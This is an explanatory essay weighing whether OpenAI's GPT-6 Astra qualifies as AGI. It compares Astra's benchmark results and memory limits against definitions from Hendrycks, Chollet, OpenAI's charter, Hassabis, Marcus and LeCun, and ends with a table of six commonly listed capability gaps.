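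Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. He used the rest of the post to congratulate OpenAI and mention the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra and another 400,000 on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had made the same claim in March, when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He also said in March that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and that it had already arrived for certain tasks. Huang had an obvious interest in selling chips, and he gave no argument that anyone could check. Nvidia announced his resignation in November.

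### Astra against the published tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition, test or threshold when he declared AGI. The society, which supports research on general intelligence, added that the field has no generally accepted test. It therefore compared Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation.

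Some of these tests require a body or a long period of work. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. In computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, it has to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Astra has no results on several of the abilities researchers have proposed. The comparison for the imitation game relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

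Astra's published scores are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The same percentage can be strong or weak by human standards, depending on the test. No single person could answer 57% of the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so that score is superhuman there, but it would be poor on routine office work.

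The society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Astra then helped put the proof into a form that software could check. The result is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence about whether Astra, the product it released, is AGI.

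### A scorecard of ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a much more precise standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which classifies human mental abilities based on a century of intelligence tests. They scored ten abilities out of 10 points each, so a total of 100 would mean AGI.

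| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

"Storage" means learning new information and retaining it, and "retrieval" means recalling what the model already knows, fluently and without making things up. Both models scored zero for storage. Hendrycks and colleagues regarded long context windows and outside search as workarounds for this weakness. *Continual Learning*, an essay on their paper, agrees that these only create an illusion of memory, and gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

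These scores predate both Astra and the version of ChatGPT's memory that rewrites its own notes. Anyone scoring the newer systems would have to decide whether notes count as memory. Brockman would say that a model remembers if it can tell its owner on Friday which plants it watered on Monday. Someone who treats the notes as a workaround would still give it few points or none.

Another limit of the scorecard is that it measures how many of an educated adult's abilities a model has, but not how far the model exceeds people in any of them. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would score no higher in that subject.

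The equal weights are also open to dispute. A model with full marks in everything except storage would score 90, which sounds close to AGI even if it forgot every conversation. According to *Continual Learning*, Fourati (2025) objected to the simple average and proposed a measure based on the generalised mean:

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the ten marks as fractions of the maximum. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 57%. A smaller *p* gives more influence to the weakest marks. With *p* = ½, GPT-5 gets 49%, and as *p* approaches 0, its score approaches zero because one of its marks is zero. Fourati combines the results over a range of *p*. This approach makes sense if general intelligence needs all the abilities to work together, but less if a strong ability can make up for a weak one, as a person with a poor memory may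 get by with a good diary.

### Efficiency, economic work and the human range

The ARC Prize Foundation uses a different standard, which comes from its co-founder François Chollet. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. By this standard, learning an unfamiliar game in a few minutes is much stronger evidence of intelligence than a high score in a subject the model has trained on heavily. With OpenAI's own context features, Astra had a near-perfect score on the foundation's games and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize cautions that mastering these games does not prove AGI.

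That caution is justified because the games count the actions a model takes but not the enormous amount of training that came before. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach objects to how much training models need. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to have read far less, yet to learn and reason better. That standard is stricter than human level, and no leading language model comes near it.

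OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman did not apply this definition at the launch, and it would have made his claim harder to defend. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, and none of the six models Epoch AI tested met its standard for an employee. Because the definition also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", a model that needs a person to check each result may be very valuable without meeting it.

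Hassabis uses the widest standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those that hardly any individual has. He uses it because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence. He has asked whether a system could invent Go, not just play it, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

A model can also be general without being very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because those models could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, from the same year, also separates breadth from performance, and puts ChatGPT at the lowest level of general systems, "emerging". This distinction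 explains how informed people can disagree by several years about when AGI arrived. It also makes the announcement of September 2026 less interesting, since on Agüera y Arcas's view AGI already existed and Astra only improved on it.

### Thompson on continuous learning

Ben Thompson, who interviewed Brockman, defines AGI as AI that learns continuously. In a post on his site, Stratechery, he describes planning a home server in August with the help of Claude Fable 5, whose training data ended in January. Memory chip prices had risen sharply since then, so Claude's estimates were badly wrong, and it kept advising him to wait because prices would surely fall soon.

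A web search could have corrected the prices, so that part of the example doesn't require continuous learning. The advice to wait is more telling, because someone who had followed the market for those seven months would probably have changed their expectations as well as their list of prices.

Thompson also considers the argument that AGI arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code, because its harness kept notes, which simulated continuous learning. He rejects the argument because the model itself stayed frozen, but concedes that the distinction may not matter much in practice, since people also made their greatest progress by writing things down. Brockman was surprised by how well notes had worked. He said that two years earlier OpenAI would have expected to need extremely long contexts, but short contexts with a scratchpad went "unreasonably far".

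Brockman also said that several of the skills OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written during 2026 now made Astra perform worse. These skills were instructions that showed the company's models how to do things its way, and Astra could find better methods than the ones they prescribed. Instructions can therefore become outdated when the model improves, even if nothing else has changed. This is a problem for the idea that each new model can simply inherit the last one's notes. Unlike a skilled employee, who stops using an old method after finding a better one, a model will keep receiving the old instruction until someone removes it.

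### Robustness and open-ended work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the launch. He had long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, meaning explicit descriptions of what exists in a situation and how it behaves. He felt vindicated when ARC Prize reported that Astra wrote such descriptions of the games. But he said the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected the best results where answers can be checked, and many failures in open-ended real-world tasks.

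Marcus called these views very tentative, but later evidence has mostly supported them. Astra was inconsistent on ShellBench's everyday requests, and METR found the same contrast between tasks that software can grade and tasks that need judgement.

Astra looks close to passing parts of Marcus's own test. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI could do ten very different tasks by the end of 2027, with eight successes counting as strong evidence of generality. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check. Astra's results in ARC Prize's games and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof come close to these two, although the bet requires success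 with almost any game and with arbitrary proofs. Another task, writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, would be much harder to judge.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a related argument in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Developers can reward work on checkable tasks automatically, so the main question is whether the skills models gain from those tasks transfer to open-ended ones. METR's results on designing evaluations suggest that some do, but one task is not enough to show whether the overall gap is closing.

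### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models, argues that text is the wrong source for learning how the world works. He uses "world model" to mean a model that predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would change. An agent with one could plan by comparing the predicted results of its possible actions.

LeCun supports this with an estimate of how much a child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 115 trillion bytes. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, holds about 90 trillion bytes. So a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text.

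The comparison shows that text is not the only large source of data, but raw bytes overstate what a child learns from vision because much of what the eye sends is nearly the same from one moment to the next. People blind from birth also develop general intelligence, though they still learn from touch, sound and movement.

The evidence on whether Astra is AGI is mixed. It could work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but only in small, predictable worlds. In *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman*, 张 reports that Brockman described users who had Astra turn real rooms into 3D models and design parts that a factory could make. These examples are striking, but they don't show how often Astra succeeds. Visual errors were the main weakness on Humanity's First Exam, and a model that misjudges where things are in a photograph would have trouble making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

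### The case for scale and engineering

Brockman believes the present approach will be enough. In April, he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go was over: "it is going to go to AGI". Recent progress is the best support for his view. Within a year, leading models learned to find nearly everything in a million tokens, and METR's estimated time horizons grew from a few hours to about a working week. Anyone who had predicted a fundamental barrier at either point would have been wrong.

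However, a trend in one ability is weak evidence about another. *Continual Learning* argues that this makes AGI impossible to forecast, because learning after release had shown no upward trend to extrapolate. That claim about learning was a fair description of leading products in 2025, but it is too strong for research, where models such as Hope have made measurable progress at a small scale.

Brockman's position also involves more than adding computing power. He told Stratechery that progress looks exponential from a distance but up close is a series of shifts from one paradigm to another, and he expected the same of memory. He and Hassabis may therefore differ mainly in confidence. Hassabis gave even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, while Brockman trusts that such ideas will arrive on schedule.

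### Six commonly listed gaps

The people in the table use different terms, and some of the gaps overlap. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to promote the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

| Gap | Listed by | Evidence from 2026 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Hassabis, Thompson | Leading products still rely on notes; methods that change the weights have worked mainly in small models | Open |
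| Long-term memory | Hassabis, Hendrycks and colleagues | Astra scored 96.3% at finding one of eight similar requests in about a million tokens; ChatGPT's memory got a quarter of time-sensitive questions wrong | Overtaken for finding text in a long context; open for keeping facts current |
| Long-range planning | Hassabis, LeCun | Astra's 50% time horizon is about a working week; it ended a simulated business year with $15,515, where a good strategy would earn about $63,000 | Overtaken for many well-defined tasks lasting days; open for months and years |
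| Consistency | Hassabis, Marcus | GPT-6.2 Astra answered all sixteen attempts correctly in 92.4% of families of easy questions; GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts in 48.8% of ShellBench cases | Nearly overtaken for short questions; open for agents |
| World models | LeCun, Marcus | Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels; visual errors remain common | Overtaken for small, predictable worlds; open for the physical one |
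| Original ideas | Hassabis, Goertzel | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem; METR rated the best model borderline at designing evaluations | Overtaken for solving open problems; open for choosing them |

The biggest change is in the last row. OpenAI's internal model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under certain conditions, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Brockman called it proof that AI can produce new knowledge. In November, AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. These results contradict the claim that language models only repackage what people already know.

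Hassabis's standard, however, was that systems should come up with their own conjectures instead of proving existing ones, and mathematicians had posed these two questions long before. The distinction is real but easy to exaggerate, because a proof that experts failed to find for decades needs new ideas too. The proofs don't show whether a model can recognise which questions are worth asking. That ability is also harder to test, since people may need years to find out whether a new question was a good one.

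### Which gaps would have to close

Some of the gaps matter only because people have the missing ability, while others would stop a system from doing what most definitions of AGI require. Continual learning is the most important case, and Henry Molaison is a human example. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, though he would have lost roughly the 10 points for storage on the scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues.

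But Molaison needed other people's care for the rest of his life, and he could not have learned the routines of a new office. OpenAI defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people at most work. A worker who always remained a newcomer would be a poor choice for many jobs, so a system that meets this definition needs some way to build up knowledge of a particular workplace.

A model might learn a job without changing its weights, and Brockman is right that an employer would not care where the knowledge is stored as long as the work improves. But notes may not be able to hold everything that experience teaches. Molaison got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised. A model with notes is in nearly the opposite position, because it can read that it practised yesterday, but the practice itself has not made it any better. If stronger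 models can write down enough of what they learn, they will be able to achieve what humans do without continual learning in the weights, though jobs that depend on any skills that cannot be written down will still require it.

Perfect consistency cannot be a requirement for AGI, because people don't have it either, even on easy questions. An autonomous worker needs to fail rarely enough for the job and to notice when something has gone wrong. The acceptable failure rate differs from job to job, so a model may qualify for some occupations years before others.

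Plumbers and nurses need to understand the physical world, but bookkeepers need this much less. Whether AGI requires such understanding therefore depends on whether "most economically valuable work" includes manual work. LeCun would answer that even bookkeepers plan by imagining consequences, and that a system trained mainly on text will do this badly. If he is right, such a system should also plan badly in tasks that involve no physical work. Astra's modest earnings in the simulated vending business are consistent with that, but they could also have a simpler explanation, such as poor bargaining.

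Long-range planning is harder to dismiss as a human peculiarity, since anyone who runs a project for a year has to keep pursuing a distant goal while circumstances change. Einstein's level of originality cannot be necessary for AGI if AGI means matching an educated adult, because almost no adult has it. Hassabis requires it only because he compares AI with everything that human minds have achieved. A system could meet OpenAI's definition, do most people's jobs better than they can, and still fail his test.
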